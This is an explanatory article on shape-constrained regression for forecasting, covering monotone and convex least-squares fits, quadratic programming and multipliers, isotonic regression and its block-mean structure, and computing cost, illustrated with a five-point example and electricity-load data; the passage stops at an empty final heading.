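# Shape-constrained regression for forecasting: monotone and convex fits, isotonic regression and their computing cost

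## Forecasting by regression when the direction of an effect is known

Shape-constrained regression methods fit a curve to data when the analyst knows something about the curve's shape, such as that it is monotone or convex, but has no formula for it. A retailer may be confident that demand for a product falls as its price rises, without knowing whether it falls in a straight line. A health agency knows that a cumulative count of cases cannot drop from one week to the next. These methods express such knowledge, called a shape constraint, as inequalities that the fitted values must satisfy. Among the values that satisfy the inequalities, they choose those closest to the data.

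### How regression produces a forecast

Regression estimates how a quantity of interest, such as monthly sales, varies with one or more predictors, which are other quantities that carry information about it. The forecaster fits the relation to past data, inserts the predictor values for a future period and reads off the result. The textbook chapter *Causal models and predictors* does this with monthly sales and advertising expenses for one product. A straight line fitted to the months from January 2005 to August 2020 came out as

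Sales = 4,241.03 + 48.77 × Advertising,

so a month with an advertising budget of 200 gets a sales forecast of about 13,995. Advertising need not cause the sales for this to work. The relation only has to go on holding.

A predictor is useful only if its value, or a forecast of it, is available in time. Public holidays, promotions and a firm's own prices are known in advance, but weather is not, so a forecast of ice-cream sales that depends on temperature needs a temperature forecast first. Past values of the series can also serve as predictors. Giles (2013) explained on an econometrics blog that a model that uses last period's value can forecast the next period from a value already on record. To forecast two periods ahead, the model needs next period's value, which is not yet known, so a genuine forecast has to use the one-period forecast instead.

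Forecasts of electricity load, the power that customers draw from the grid, often combine all of these. Triebe, Passow and colleagues (2025), in *Extending Load Forecasting from Zonal Aggregates to Individual Nodes*, built a model for MISO, which runs the transmission grid across 15 US states. At 2 p.m. each day, the model forecasts the load for every hour of the following day from calendar terms, temperature forecasts and the load of the previous 15 days.

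Fitting needs a rule for what counts as close to the data. Least squares, the most common rule, takes the difference between each observed value $y_i$ and the fitted value $f(x_i)$ at the same predictor value, squares it, and adds up the squares:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - f(x_i))^2$$

Here n is the number of observations. The best fit is the function f with the smallest sum among those the analyst allows. Squaring stops positive and negative misses from cancelling and gives one large miss more weight than several small ones that add up to the same size.

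A small sum of squares on past data is weak evidence that a forecast will be good, because the model was fitted to those data. Forecasters therefore look at out-of-sample error, the error on observations not used in fitting, which in forecasting are later ones. In the advertising example, the line was refitted for each of the twelve months after August 2020, using all earlier data, and its forecast was compared with actual sales. The forecasts missed by 1,954 on average, against 4,810 for exponential smoothing, a method that extrapolates the sales series alone. Adding eleven indicator variables for the months of the year raised the average miss to 2,590. The sum of squares on the fitted data could not have revealed this, because extra predictors never increase it.

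The test must also use only information the forecaster would have had at the time. The lecture notes *Forecasting and Model Evaluation* distinguish ex-ante forecasts, which use forecasts of any predictors whose real values would have been unavailable, from ex-post forecasts, which use the values that later occurred. A load model tested with observed temperatures looks more accurate than it will be in use.

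### Monotone and convex effects

A function is monotone if it never decreases, or never increases, as the predictor rises, though it may be flat in places. The standard decreasing example is demand as a function of price, one of the first examples in the review *Isotonic and Convex Regression* (2025). Demand is expected to fall as price rises if everything else is held fixed. A hotel that charges most in August may also sell most rooms in August, and its raw records would then show demand rising with price. To fit a decreasing curve to such records, a forecaster has to include season as a predictor too.

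A function is convex if its slope never decreases from left to right. Equivalently, a straight line between any two points of the curve (a chord) lies on or above the curve. A convex curve can fall and then rise, or it can fall all the way, less and less steeply. In the textbook's price example, a cut from $5.99 to $4.99 lifts demand much more than a cut from $9.99 to $8.99, so demand is decreasing and convex in price. A concave curve is a convex curve turned upside down.

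A relation can be convex without being monotone, as electricity load against temperature shows. The US Energy Information Administration (EIA) reports that load across the country is generally lowest in spring and autumn, when buildings need little heating or cooling. In the MISO data, Triebe and colleagues found a V-shaped relation between load and temperature, with its lowest point at 57°F (about 14°C).

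A monotonicity constraint would be a mistake here. If a forecaster required load never to fall as temperature rises, the fit could not follow the drop in load from freezing to mild weather, and would at best be flat at an average level over that range. Forecasts would then be too high on mild days and too low on the coldest ones, when underestimating load is most harmful to the grid. A convexity constraint allows load to fall, reach a minimum and rise again, and lets the data determine the temperature at which the minimum occurs.

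Convexity is plausible for load, though not guaranteed. It requires the curve to get steeper, or at least no flatter, as the temperature moves in either direction from the point of lowest load. Once most heaters in a region are running at full power, further cold can add little load. If so, the curve flattens at the cold end, and a convex fit would be somewhat wrong there and reasonable elsewhere.

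A weaker requirement would be that load falls to some turning point and rises after it, with no condition on steepness. Guntuboyina and Sen (2017), in *Nonparametric Shape-restricted Regression*, treat this as unimodal regression. This allows the flattening, but because the turning point is unknown, the allowed curves form a collection of convex sets, one for each possible turning point, instead of a single convex set. That makes the problem less convenient than monotone or convex fitting.

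### A formula, a free curve or a shape

Most regression in practice starts from a formula with a few unknown numbers. For electricity load, a common formula uses degree hours. Roberts, Zhang and colleagues (2021) used them in *Using Temperature Sensitivity to Estimate Shiftable Electricity Demand*, which covers 31 regions spanning the continental United States. They replaced the temperature T, in degrees Celsius, with two predictors, cooling degree hours, max(T − 18, 0), and heating degree hours, max(18 − T, 0). If load rises with both, the fitted curve of load against temperature is a V with its lowest point at 18°C.

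The formula is compact and easy to explain, and the model predicted demand accurately in years left out of the fit. But the formula assumes the temperature at which load is lowest, and in the MISO data that temperature is about four degrees lower. Nam and Seo (2025), in *Nonlinear Temperature Sensitivity of Residential Electricity Demand*, criticize degree-day formulas in general for needing an arbitrary threshold. If the assumption is wrong, more data will not correct the resulting error, which statisticians call bias.

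At the other extreme, the analyst can let the curve go wherever the data lead. Five observations are enough to show what happens then. Take predictor values x = 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and responses y = (1, 6, 4, 2, 7). The least-squares straight line is 1.6 + 0.8x. It misses the second point by 2.8 and the fourth by the same amount in the other direction:

| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
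| Observed y | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Fitted by the line | 2.4 | 3.2 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 5.6 |
| Squared error | 1.96 | 7.84 | 0 | 7.84 | 1.96 |

The line's squared errors add up to 19.6. A cubic polynomial, with four free coefficients, passes through all five points exactly, so its squared error is zero. At x = 6 the line gives a forecast of 6.4 and the cubic gives 26, nearly four times the largest value in the data. If the dip from 6 to 2 was noise, the cubic's forecast is based on that noise. This problem is called overfitting, and the corresponding kind of error is variance: another five observations from the same source could have produced a very different curve.

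In practice, free-curve methods smooth, usually by averaging over nearby observations or by penalising wiggles. The analyst has to choose how much to smooth, and the fit depends on that choice.

A shape constraint restricts the curve in another way. Suppose the forecaster knows only that y cannot fall as x rises. The fit can then be any nondecreasing function, including upward-sloping lines, staircases and curves that bend either way. The line 1.6 + 0.8x is nondecreasing, so the best nondecreasing fit has a squared error of at most 19.6. The error cannot be zero, because the data fall from 6 to 4 to 2 and a nondecreasing fit cannot follow them. A straight line is also convex, so the best convex fit also has a squared error of at most 19.6.

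Guntuboyina and Sen stress the practical advantage that least squares under a shape constraint has no smoothing parameter to tune. The constraint alone keeps the fit from following every point. However, the fitted curves are not smooth. A monotone fit is typically a staircase, and a convex one is a chain of straight segments. The fits are also of limited help beyond the range of the data. If the curve never falls, its value at x = 6 is no lower than its value at x = 5, but the constraint does not determine how much higher it is. A false constraint, like a false formula, causes error that more data will not remove. Tests on held-back data are needed to tell whether a true constraint lowers out-of-sample error enough to be useful.

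### Origins

The field grew out of two papers. In 1954, Clifford Hildreth wanted to estimate production functions, which relate the output of a farm or factory to its inputs. Economic reasoning suggested that each additional unit of input adds no more output than the one before, which makes the function concave, and Hildreth computed the least-squares fit assuming only concavity. In 1955, H. D. Brunk estimated monotone functions by maximum likelihood, which chooses the fit that makes the observed data most probable and is equivalent to least squares when the errors are normally distributed. Researchers in biology, psychology, genetics and other fields later used these methods. In finance, as Guntuboyina and Sen note, theory requires the price of a call option (a right to buy a share at a fixed price) to be a decreasing and convex function of that fixed price.

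### How running time grows

A straight line has two unknown numbers, which a computer finds by going through the data once and adding up a few sums. A shape-constrained fit has at least one unknown per observation, tied together by inequalities, and the work can grow much faster than the data. O( ) notation is the standard way to describe this growth. A method has running time O(g(n)) if, for all large enough numbers of observations n, it takes at most some constant times g(n) steps. The notation leaves out this constant, which does not depend on n, so an O(n) method can be slower than an O(n²) method on a small data set but is faster on a large enough one.

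The differences are large at sizes that forecasters meet every day. Hourly load data reach n = 10,000 in about fourteen months. On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, and with the constant set to one, the times are:

| Steps | Number at n = 10,000 | Time | If n doubles |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 10 thousand | 10 microseconds | 2 times as long |
| n² | 100 million | 0.1 seconds | 4 times as long |
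| n³ | 1 trillion | about 17 minutes | 8 times as long |

Seventeen minutes may be tolerable for a single fit, but a test like the one on the advertising data needs a new fit for each of twelve months. That would take more than three hours at n³ steps per fit and about a second at n². A grid operator who wants a separate curve for each of a hundred locations would need a hundred times as long.

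## Monotonicity and convexity as inequalities in a quadratic programme

There are infinitely many nondecreasing functions, so finding the one closest to the data looks like an endless search. It reduces to n numbers because the sum of squared errors depends on a function only through its values at the observed predictor values. Sort the observations so that $x_1 < x_2 < \dots < x_n$, and write $f_i$ for the fitted value $f(x_i)$. The quantity to minimise is

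$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (y_i - f_i)^2$$

The factor one half does not affect which values are best. It cancels a 2 in the derivatives and keeps the arithmetic below simple.

### From a shape to a list of inequalities

If f never decreases, then $f_1 \le f_2 \le \dots \le f_n$. Conversely, any n numbers in this order are the values of some nondecreasing function, such as the one that joins neighbouring points $(x_i, f_i)$ with straight lines. The n−1 inequalities $f_i \le f_{i+1}$ therefore express the whole constraint, although it applies to infinitely many points. Inequalities between more distant observations are redundant, since $f_1 \le f_2$ and $f_2 \le f_3$ already give $f_1 \le f_3$.

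Convexity works the same way with slopes in place of values. The n fitted values have n−1 slopes between neighbours, and convexity requires that these slopes never decrease:

$$\frac{f_2 - f_1}{x_2 - x_1} \le \frac{f_3 - f_2}{x_3 - x_2} \le \dots \le \frac{f_n - f_{n-1}}{x_n - x_{n-1}}$$

That makes n−2 inequalities. *Isotonic and Convex Regression* explains that a convex function through the points exists if and only if these inequalities hold, and that joining the points with straight lines again gives one. The x values are known, so each inequality is linear in the unknowns. With equally spaced x, each reduces to $2f_i \le f_{i-1} + f_{i+1}$, so no inner value may exceed the average of its two neighbours.

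Monotone and convex fitting both minimise a quadratic function subject to linear inequalities, so each is a quadratic programme. For the five-point data set, both programmes have five unknowns, with four inequalities in the monotone case and three in the convex case.

To fit demand that is both convex and decreasing in price, a forecaster needs to add only one inequality to the convex programme, requiring the last slope to be at most zero. The slopes of a convex curve never decrease, so all the earlier slopes are then at most zero too. For several predictors, *Nonparametric Least Squares Estimation of a Multivariate Convex Regression Function* (2010) adds to the convex programme the condition that every slope be zero or negative.

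### Why there is only one best set of fitted values

Suppose two different sets of fitted values, u and v, both satisfied the inequalities and tied for the smallest error. Their midpoint would satisfy the inequalities as well, because averaging two ordered lists gives an ordered list, and likewise for ordered slopes. But the midpoint is closer to the data:

$$\left\|y - \tfrac{u+v}{2}\right\|^2 = \tfrac12\|y-u\|^2 + \tfrac12\|y-v\|^2 - \tfrac14\|u-v\|^2$$

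Here $\|\cdot\|^2$ is the sum of squares of a list of numbers. If u and v differ, the last term is strictly negative, so u and v were not the best after all.

The argument fails for unimodal regression, where the turning point is unknown. For the observations (0, 1, 0), the fits (0, ½, ½) and (½, ½, 0) tie for the smallest squared error, 0.5, among curves that fall and then rise. Their midpoint, (¼, ½, ¼), rises and then falls, so it is not permitted and cannot break the tie.

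### Multipliers as forces

A mechanical analogy shows how to recognise the solution. Baes's *Convex Optimization Lecture 6* works through a system of two masses held between two walls by three springs, which settles where the energy in the springs is lowest, subject to the masses not overlapping. Least squares under a monotonicity constraint has the same structure. Each observation has a bead that can slide up and down at its own x, and a spring of stiffness 1 ties the bead to the observed value $y_i$. When the bead is at height $f_i$, the spring stores energy $\frac12(y_i - f_i)^2$, so the total energy is the objective. Without the constraint, every bead would rest at its observed value.

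The constraint $f_i \le f_{i+1}$ acts as a stop that keeps bead i from rising above bead i+1. When the two beads are level and their springs press them together, the stop pushes bead i down and bead i+1 up with an equal force $\lambda_i$. This force is the multiplier of the constraint. At rest the forces on each bead cancel:

$$(y_i - f_i) - \lambda_i + \lambda_{i-1} = 0, \qquad \lambda_0 = \lambda_n = 0$$

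Three further conditions go with this balance. The fitted values must satisfy the inequalities. No multiplier may be negative, because a stop can only push beads apart. A multiplier must also be zero wherever there is a gap between the beads, since a stop that touches nothing exerts no force. With the balance, these are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, which William Karush proved in a 1939 master's thesis and Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker rediscovered in 1951. Boyd and Vandenberghe's *Convex Optimization* shows that for a convex problem, which includes both programmes here, any values and multipliers that meet all four conditions are optimal. A proposed solution can therefore be checked in a few lines, however it was found.

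The middle three of the observations (1, 6, 4, 2, 7) are in decreasing order. Suppose the stops between these three beads are active, so that their fitted values share one value c. Adding their balance equations cancels the forces between them and leaves (6 − c) + (4 − c) + (2 − c) = 0, so c = 4. The first and last beads stay at their observations, which gives the fit (1, 4, 4, 4, 7). The second bead's spring pulls it up with force 2, so the stop above it pushes it down with force 2. The third bead's spring is slack, so the bead passes this force on to the stop above it. The fourth bead's spring pulls it down with force 2, which balances the upward push from the stop below. The multipliers are (0, 2, 2, 0). None is negative, so the fit is optimal, with squared error 4 + 0 + 4 = 8.

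A guess that all five beads share the value 4 fails the check. The spring on the first bead would pull it down with force 3, so balance would require $\lambda_1 = -3$. The stop would then have to hold the bead up, which it cannot do, so the bead drops to 1.

For the convex fit, the constraint at an inner point i is $2f_i - f_{i-1} - f_{i+1} \le 0$. If its multiplier is μ, it pushes the middle bead down with force 2μ and each neighbour up with force μ, much as a stiff bar resists bending. Suppose the constraints at x = 2 and x = 3 are active. Then the first four fitted values lie on a straight line, and the fifth is free as long as the curve bends upward at x = 4. The least-squares line through the first four observations is 3 + 0.1x, and the fifth bead stays at 7. The fit is (3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 3.4, 7), with multipliers 2.1 at x = 2, 1.4 at x = 3 and 0 at x = 4:

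| x | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observed y | 1 | 6 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Convex fit | 3.1 | 3.2 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 7 |
| Spring force, y − fit | −2.1 | 2.8 | 0.7 | −1.4 | 0 |
| Force from the constraint at x = 2 | 2.1 | −4.2 | 2.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Force from the constraint at x = 3 | 0 | 1.4 | −2.8 | 1.4 | 0 |

The forces in each column add up to zero, and the squared error is 14.7. The slope jumps from 0.1 to 3.6 at x = 4, so the constraint there is slack and its multiplier is zero, as it must be. The fit is also nondecreasing, so it is the best fit that is both convex and nondecreasing.

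The spring forces in the table add up to zero, and so do the forces multiplied by x (−2.1 + 5.6 + 2.1 − 5.6). Ghosal and Sen (2016), in *On Univariate Convex Regression*, prove that this is true of every convex least-squares fit. Adding a straight line to a convex function leaves it convex, so the fit would already include any line that could reduce the remaining errors. In a monotone fit, each flat stretch is the average of its observations, but they warn that a straight stretch of a convex fit need not be the regression line of its own observations, because neighbouring stretches have to meet at the kink. It is one here only because a single observation lies beyond the kink, and the last segment can pass exactly through it.

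Boyd and Vandenberghe also show that, to first order, a multiplier gives the rate at which the optimal objective changes as its constraint loosens or tightens. Suppose the monotone programme allowed a fall of up to 0.1 between the second and third values. That constraint's multiplier is 2, so the objective, which is half the squared error, should drop by about 0.2. The exact drop is 0.197, which takes the squared error from 8 to about 7.61. A large multiplier marks a place where the data conflict strongly with the assumed shape, either because of noise or because the assumption is false there.

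### Between and beyond the data

The programme determines n numbers, but a forecast needs a function. Any function of the right shape that passes through the fitted values is an equally good solution, because the objective takes no account of anything in between. How much freedom this leaves depends on the shape and the place. At x = 3.5 neither fit leaves any: the monotone fit is flat there at 4, and the convex fit lies on its straight stretch at 3.35. Elsewhere the gap can be wide:

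| | Possible values at x = 4.5 | Possible values at x = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Monotone fit | 4 to 7 | at least 7 |
| Convex fit | 3.45 to 5.2 | at least 10.6 |
| Straight line 1.6 + 0.8x | 5.2 | 6.4 |

The bound of 10.6 is the last fitted value plus the last slope, 7 + 3.6, since a convex curve cannot become less steep. The straight line is also nondecreasing and convex, but its forecast of 6.4 is below both bounds because they start from the fitted value of 7 at x = 5, where the line's value is only 5.6.

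Neither constraint sets an upper limit at x = 6, so a forecast there also needs an extrapolation rule. The usual choices are to hold the last value of a monotone fit, which gives 7, and to extend the last segment of a convex fit, which gives 10.6. Each is the lowest value its constraint permits. If the true curve keeps rising and the last fitted value is accurate, holding that value produces forecasts that are too low.

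However, the fitted value at the end may be inaccurate. Both fits pass through the last observation, so all of its noise carries over into the forecasts for x = 6. If the last observation had been 8 instead of 7, the monotone forecast would have risen by 1 and the convex forecast by 2, because the extra unit raises both the end point and the final slope of the convex fit. Ghosal and Sen prove that the convex fit is inconsistent at the ends of the predictor's range, so the fitted value there does not converge to the true value as n grows. They also prove that the slope there is unbounded.

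How much this matters depends on the predictor. If it is temperature or price, most future values fall within the observed range, and the model extrapolates only in a record heat wave or at an untried price. If the predictor is time, as with a cumulative case count, every forecast is an extrapolation, and knowing that the count cannot fall gives only a lower bound on the forecast.

### Models with coefficients

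Forecasters often prefer a model with a moderate number of coefficients to one free value per observation. Such a model is a weighted sum of chosen functions, called basis functions:

$$f(x) = \theta_1\phi_1(x) + \theta_2\phi_2(x) + \dots + \theta_D\phi_D(x)$$

The basis functions $\phi_k$ might be powers of x, waves of different frequencies, or hinges that are zero up to some point and then rise linearly. Cooling degree hours, for example, are a hinge that starts at 18°C. The model is linear in the coefficients $\theta_k$ even when the curve is not linear in x, so the sum of squared errors is a quadratic function of them.

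Shape requirements remain linear too. The condition f(a) ≤ f(b) becomes

$$\sum_{k=1}^{D} \theta_k \left(\phi_k(a) - \phi_k(b)\right) \le 0$$

in which the brackets contain known numbers. *Online Inference of Constrained Optimization* (2025) sets up monotone fitting in this way, with a mean squared error to minimise and constraints on the coefficients. In the simplest case, a straight line a + bx, monotonicity is the single inequality b ≥ 0.

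The convex fit of the five points can itself take this form. Ghosal and Sen write every convex least-squares fit as a straight line plus hinges that start at observed x values, with positive coefficients on the hinges. A positive coefficient is an upward change of slope, so convexity becomes a set of sign conditions. For the five points the result is

$$f(x) = 3 + 0.1x + 3.5\max(x - 4, 0)$$

This reproduces the fitted values and also gives 10.6 at x = 6. A model with coefficients has a value at every x, so the choice of basis functions determines the extrapolation, even if the forecaster didn't consider it. The cubic's forecast of 26 at x = 6 also resulted from its basis functions. The choice also determines the curve between observations, where a flexible model may violate a shape constraint that holds at every data point.

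### The closed form in WeaKL

Without inequalities, such a model has an explicit solution. Doumèche, Bach and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting time series with constraints*, build a forecasting framework on this fact and call it WeaKL, short for weak kernel learner. For a single target series it minimises

$$L(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} |f_\theta(x_i) - y_i|^2 + \|M\theta\|^2$$

where $f_\theta$ is the model with coefficients θ, and the matrix M sets a penalty that discourages large coefficients, usually those of the fastest waves, so that the curve stays smooth. L is quadratic in θ, so its derivatives are linear in θ. Setting them to zero gives D linear equations in D unknowns, with the solution

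$$\hat\theta = (\Phi^*\Phi + nM^*M)^{-1}\Phi^* y$$

Row i of Φ contains the D basis functions evaluated at $x_i$, and the star means transpose when the entries are real. The solution is unique if Mθ = 0 only when θ = 0.

With D coefficients and n observations, the computation takes O(D³ + D²n) steps. Building the D × D matrix Φ\*Φ takes about D² steps per observation, and solving the equations takes about D³. Doumèche and colleagues report that the computation takes less than ten seconds on a standard graphics processor for up to 1,000 coefficients and 100,000 observations. At that size, building the matrix accounts for nearly all the steps, because D²n is 100 billion and D³ is only 1 billion. The number of steps grows in proportion to n if D is fixed, but as n³ if there is one coefficient per observation.

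Fast fits make tuning practical, because the forecaster has to try many penalties and compare them on held-out data. Doumèche and colleagues trained 160,000 models, each on eight years of electricity data, in under five minutes on one graphics processor.

### Why equalities keep the formula and inequalities remove it

WeaKL also handles constraints, but of a different kind. Doumèche and colleagues use "shape constraints" to mean structural choices, such as requiring the model to be a sum of separate effects of each predictor. Some of their other constraints are linear equalities, such as requiring the national electricity load of France to equal the load of the north plus the load of the south. The forecaster can use such an equality to express some coefficients through the others, then minimise over the rest. The objective is still quadratic and now unconstrained, so the same formula applies,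 with Φ replaced by ΦP for a matrix P that encodes the substitution.

Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Introduction to Applied Linear Algebra*, show that least squares with p equality constraints becomes one square system of linear equations in the coefficients and p multipliers. The multiplier of an equality constraint may have either sign, so its sign needs no checking.

The forecaster does not know in advance whether an inequality will be active, because that depends on the data. For the line a + bx with b ≥ 0, the answer is the ordinary least-squares line if its slope is positive, and a flat line at the average of y if its slope is negative. With m inequalities there are up to 2^m combinations of active and inactive ones, each with its own linear formula. That gives 16 combinations for the monotone fit of the five points, 8 for the convex fit, and a number with more than 3,000 digits for a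 monotone fit of 10,000 observations. Baes points out that a version of the optimality conditions that lists only the active constraints cannot be used, because one would need to know them beforehand.

No single matrix formula can produce the monotone fit. WeaKL's formula multiplies the data by a fixed matrix, so reversing the sign of every observation reverses the sign of the fit. The monotone fit of (1, 6, 4, 2, 7) is (1, 4, 4, 4, 7), but the monotone fit of (−1, −6, −4, −2, −7) is −4 at all five points. Guntuboyina and Sen explain that the monotone fit with one predictor does have an explicit formula, but it takes minima and maxima over averages of neighbouring observations, so it still requires the search over combinations.

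Adding a penalty to the objective does not avoid the problem either. WeaKL can impose an approximate equality by penalising the squared difference between its two sides. But penalising the square of $f_i - f_{i+1}$ would flatten the curve instead of making it monotone, because it penalises a rise as heavily as a fall. A penalty on falls alone is not a quadratic function of the coefficients, so the fit no longer has a closed form.

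Doumèche and colleagues acknowledge that WeaKL as it stands cannot force a fitted function to be nondecreasing or convex. They note that, because its objective is convex in θ, one could add such requirements and solve a linearly constrained quadratic programme, which generally takes more computation. They expect some cases to stay fast, such as a nondecreasing function of one predictor, for which they state that the programme reduces to isotonic regression with an O(n) running time.

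## When the quadratic programme is isotonic regression

Isotonic regression takes O(n) steps to solve, far fewer than a general quadratic programme of the same size, so it is useful to know whether a given monotone fit is an isotonic regression. Doumèche and colleagues expect a nondecreasing constraint on one predictor to turn their programme into isotonic regression. But the inequalities $f_1 \le f_2 \le \dots \le f_n$ also appear in programmes with quite different solutions.

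### The definition

With the observations sorted by the predictor, isotonic regression minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i (y_i - f_i)^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad f_1 \le f_2 \le \dots \le f_n$$

The positive weights $w_i$ set how much each observation counts, and they all equal 1 in the examples below. To fit a decreasing relation, such as demand against price, we only need to reverse the inequalities.

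Observations at the same predictor value must share one fitted value. The forecaster can replace them with their average, weighted by the number of observations, because this changes the sum of squares only by a constant. For example, three months with the same price and sales of 10, 12 and 14 become one observation of 12 with weight 3.

### Every fitted value is the mean of its block

The force balance from the spring model shows what the solution looks like. Adding the balance equations for beads a to b cancels the forces between them and leaves

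$$\sum_{i=a}^{b} (y_i - f_i) = \lambda_b - \lambda_{a-1}$$

A block is a run of equal fitted values that cannot be extended. It is bordered on each side by a gap in the fitted values or the end of the data, so both multipliers on the right-hand side are zero. The differences between the block's observations and their shared fitted value therefore sum to zero, and that value is the mean of the observations.

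This does not yet tell the forecaster where the blocks begin and end. An explicit formula does:

$$f_j = \max_{a \le j}\ \min_{b \ge j}\ \frac{y_a + y_{a+1} + \dots + y_b}{b - a + 1}$$

For each a ≤ j, let m(a) be the smallest average among the intervals that start at a and end at or after j. The fitted value at j is the largest m(a).

To see why, suppose the block containing j runs from s to t and has the value c. For any interval from s to b, $\lambda_{s-1} = 0$, $\lambda_b$ is not negative and every fitted value is at least c, so the average is at least c. The interval from s to t has an average of exactly c, so the minimum for the left end s is c. For any other left end a, the interval from a to t has an average of at most c, because $\lambda_t = 0$, $\lambda_{a-1}$ is not negative and no fitted value up to t exceeds c. The minimum for a is therefore at most c.

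For the observations (1, 6, 4, 2, 7), the interval averages are:

| Left end | to x = 1 | to x = 2 | to x = 3 | to x = 4 | to x = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.67 | 3.25 | 4 |
| x = 2 | | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4.75 |
| x = 3 | | | 4 | 3 | 4.33 |
| x = 4 | | | | 2 | 4.5 |
| x = 5 | | | | | 7 |

The fitted value at x = 3 uses the top three rows and the last three columns. The row minima are 3.25, 4 and 3, and the largest, 4, is the fitted value. At x = 2 the minima are 3.25 and 4, and at x = 4 they are 3.25, 4, 3 and 2, so the fitted value is 4 at both points. These values agree with the fit (1, 4, 4, 4, 7) found earlier.

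According to *Optimal solutions to the isotonic regression problem* (Jordan, Mühlemann and Ziegel, 2019), several researchers worked out these results independently in the 1950s. Swapping the order to take the minimum over right ends of the maximum over left ends gives the same values. Guntuboyina and Sen consider the isotonic fit in some sense unique among shape-restricted least-squares fits because it has such a formula.

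The formula also shows that no fitted value can lie outside the range of the observations, and that raising one observation can never lower a fitted value. Computing the fit directly from the formula is inefficient, however, because 10,000 observations have about 50 million interval averages. The pool-adjacent-violators algorithm finds the same blocks by merging neighbours.

### Four conditions for the reduction

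A monotone least-squares programme is an isotonic regression if it has one free value per observation, no constraints other than the order, a loss that is a sum over observations, and no smoothness penalty. If any of these conditions fails, the solution can differ from the isotonic fit.

Isotonic regression fits one free value per observation, whereas a straight line has only two coefficients. The least-squares line through the five points already rises, so the monotone constraint leaves it unchanged. Its squared error is 19.6, against 8 for the isotonic fit (1, 4, 4, 4, 7).

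Adding coefficients does not always let a model reproduce the isotonic fit. A polynomial of degree four has five coefficients and can pass exactly through the values (1, 4, 4, 4, 7) at x = 1, …, 5. But if it must be nondecreasing everywhere, it has to stay at 4 from x = 2 to x = 4, and a polynomial that is constant on an interval is constant everywhere. The same is true of a finite sum of sine waves. Such models can reproduce the isotonic fit only if the constraint applies just at the observed points, which leaves the curve free to fall between them.

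The quadratic programme is isotonic regression only when it has no restriction besides the order. If the fit must be convex as well as nondecreasing, it is (3.1, 3.2, 3.3, 3.4, 7), and its first four values differ from one another and from their observations.

Upper and lower limits on the fitted values are an exception, because isotonic regression can include them and still run in O(n) time (Grotzinger and Witzgall, 1984, *Projections onto order simplexes*). With an upper limit of 5, the five-point fit becomes (1, 4, 4, 4, 5), which is the isotonic fit with any value above 5 replaced by 5.

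**A loss that adds up over observations.** Forecast errors often persist, so unexpectedly low demand today makes low demand tomorrow more likely. Generalised least squares allows for this by adding products of the errors of different observations to the sum of squares. Suppose y = (4, 0, 9), with equal error variances and a correlation of 0.5 between the errors of the last two observations. Isotonic regression gives (2, 2, 9), but generalised least squares with the same inequalities gives (2, 2, 10). The second observation is 2 below its fitted value, so the third is probably too low as well, by an estimated 0.5 × 2 = 1. The last fitted value therefore differs from its observation even though it is a block of its own, which cannot happen in isotonic regression.

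A related difficulty arises when a model adds a season effect to a monotone price effect. The loss is a sum over observations, but each fitted value also depends on season coefficients that other observations share. With the season effect held fixed, the price curve is the isotonic regression of sales minus that effect, so an algorithm can alternate between fitting the season effect and the price curve.

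**No smoothness penalty.** The observations (0, 0, 3) are already in order, so isotonic regression returns them unchanged. Now add the penalty $(f_2 - f_1)^2 + (f_3 - f_2)^2$ to the sum of squares. Setting the derivatives to zero gives

$$2f_1 - f_2 = 0, \qquad -f_1 + 3f_2 - f_3 = 0, \qquad -f_2 + 2f_3 = 3$$

with the solution (0.375, 0.75, 1.875). It is strictly increasing, so the order constraint is inactive, and none of the values is a block mean. Pastukhov (2026), in *A generalized lasso formulation of weighted and regularized (nearly-)isotonic regression on graphs*, treats this combination of order constraint and squared differences as a separate estimator, smoothed monotonic regression, and solves it with general methods for sparse quadratic programmes.

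A penalty on the absolute size of the steps, by contrast, still leaves an isotonic regression. The steps of a nondecreasing fit add up to $f_n - f_1$, which is linear in the fitted values. Adding $\lambda(f_n - f_1)$ to half the squared error therefore has the same effect as raising the first observation by λ and lowering the last by λ before an ordinary isotonic regression. With λ = 1, the five-point data become (2, 6, 4, 2, 6) and the fit is (2, 4, 4, 4, 6). The penalty reduces the influence of the last observation on forecasts beyond the data, but λ has to be tuned.

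### Other losses with the same blocks

Least squares is not the only loss that leads to block means. Jordan and colleagues restate a theorem from a 1972 book by Barlow and co-authors, which says that the isotonic fit is also the unique minimiser for every Bregman loss. Such a loss has the form

$$L(f, y) = \phi(y) - \phi(f) - \phi'(f)(y - f)$$

for a convex function φ. Squared error is the case φ(y) = y². Another is QLIKE, y/f − log(y/f) − 1, which applies to positive quantities.

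The spring model shows why the blocks stay the same under a Bregman loss. If φ is smooth, the loss pulls a bead with force φ''(f)(y − f), which is the original spring's force times a factor that depends only on the bead's height. All beads in a block are at the same height, so their spring forces are all multiplied by the same factor. Multiplying the forces between the beads by that factor too keeps each bead in balance.

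The fit of a parametric model can depend on the loss. For a line through the origin, f = bx, least squares on the five points gives a slope of 68/55, or about 1.24, while QLIKE gives the average of the ratios y/x, which is about 1.45. An analyst who fits the line therefore has to choose a loss, whereas isotonic regression only requires deciding that the target is the mean. Jordan and colleagues see this as a benefit for institutions such as weather services and central banks, whose forecasts serve many users for whom errors have different consequences.

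The result also covers yes-or-no outcomes, where the mean is a probability. *The PAV algorithm optimizes binary proper scoring rules* (2013) proves that the isotonic fit is optimal for all regular proper scoring rules, which are error measures that are lowest on average when the stated probability is the true one.

Under absolute error, each block takes its median instead of its mean. If the second observation were 9 instead of 6, least squares would give (1, 5, 5, 5, 7), because the mean of 9, 4 and 2 is 5. Absolute error would still give (1, 4, 4, 4, 7), because their median is 4. Yu and Xing, in *Exact Algorithms for Isotonic Regression and Related*, show that merging neighbouring blocks solves the problem for any convex loss summed over observations, though the block value depends on the loss.

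### The linear-time claim for penalised models

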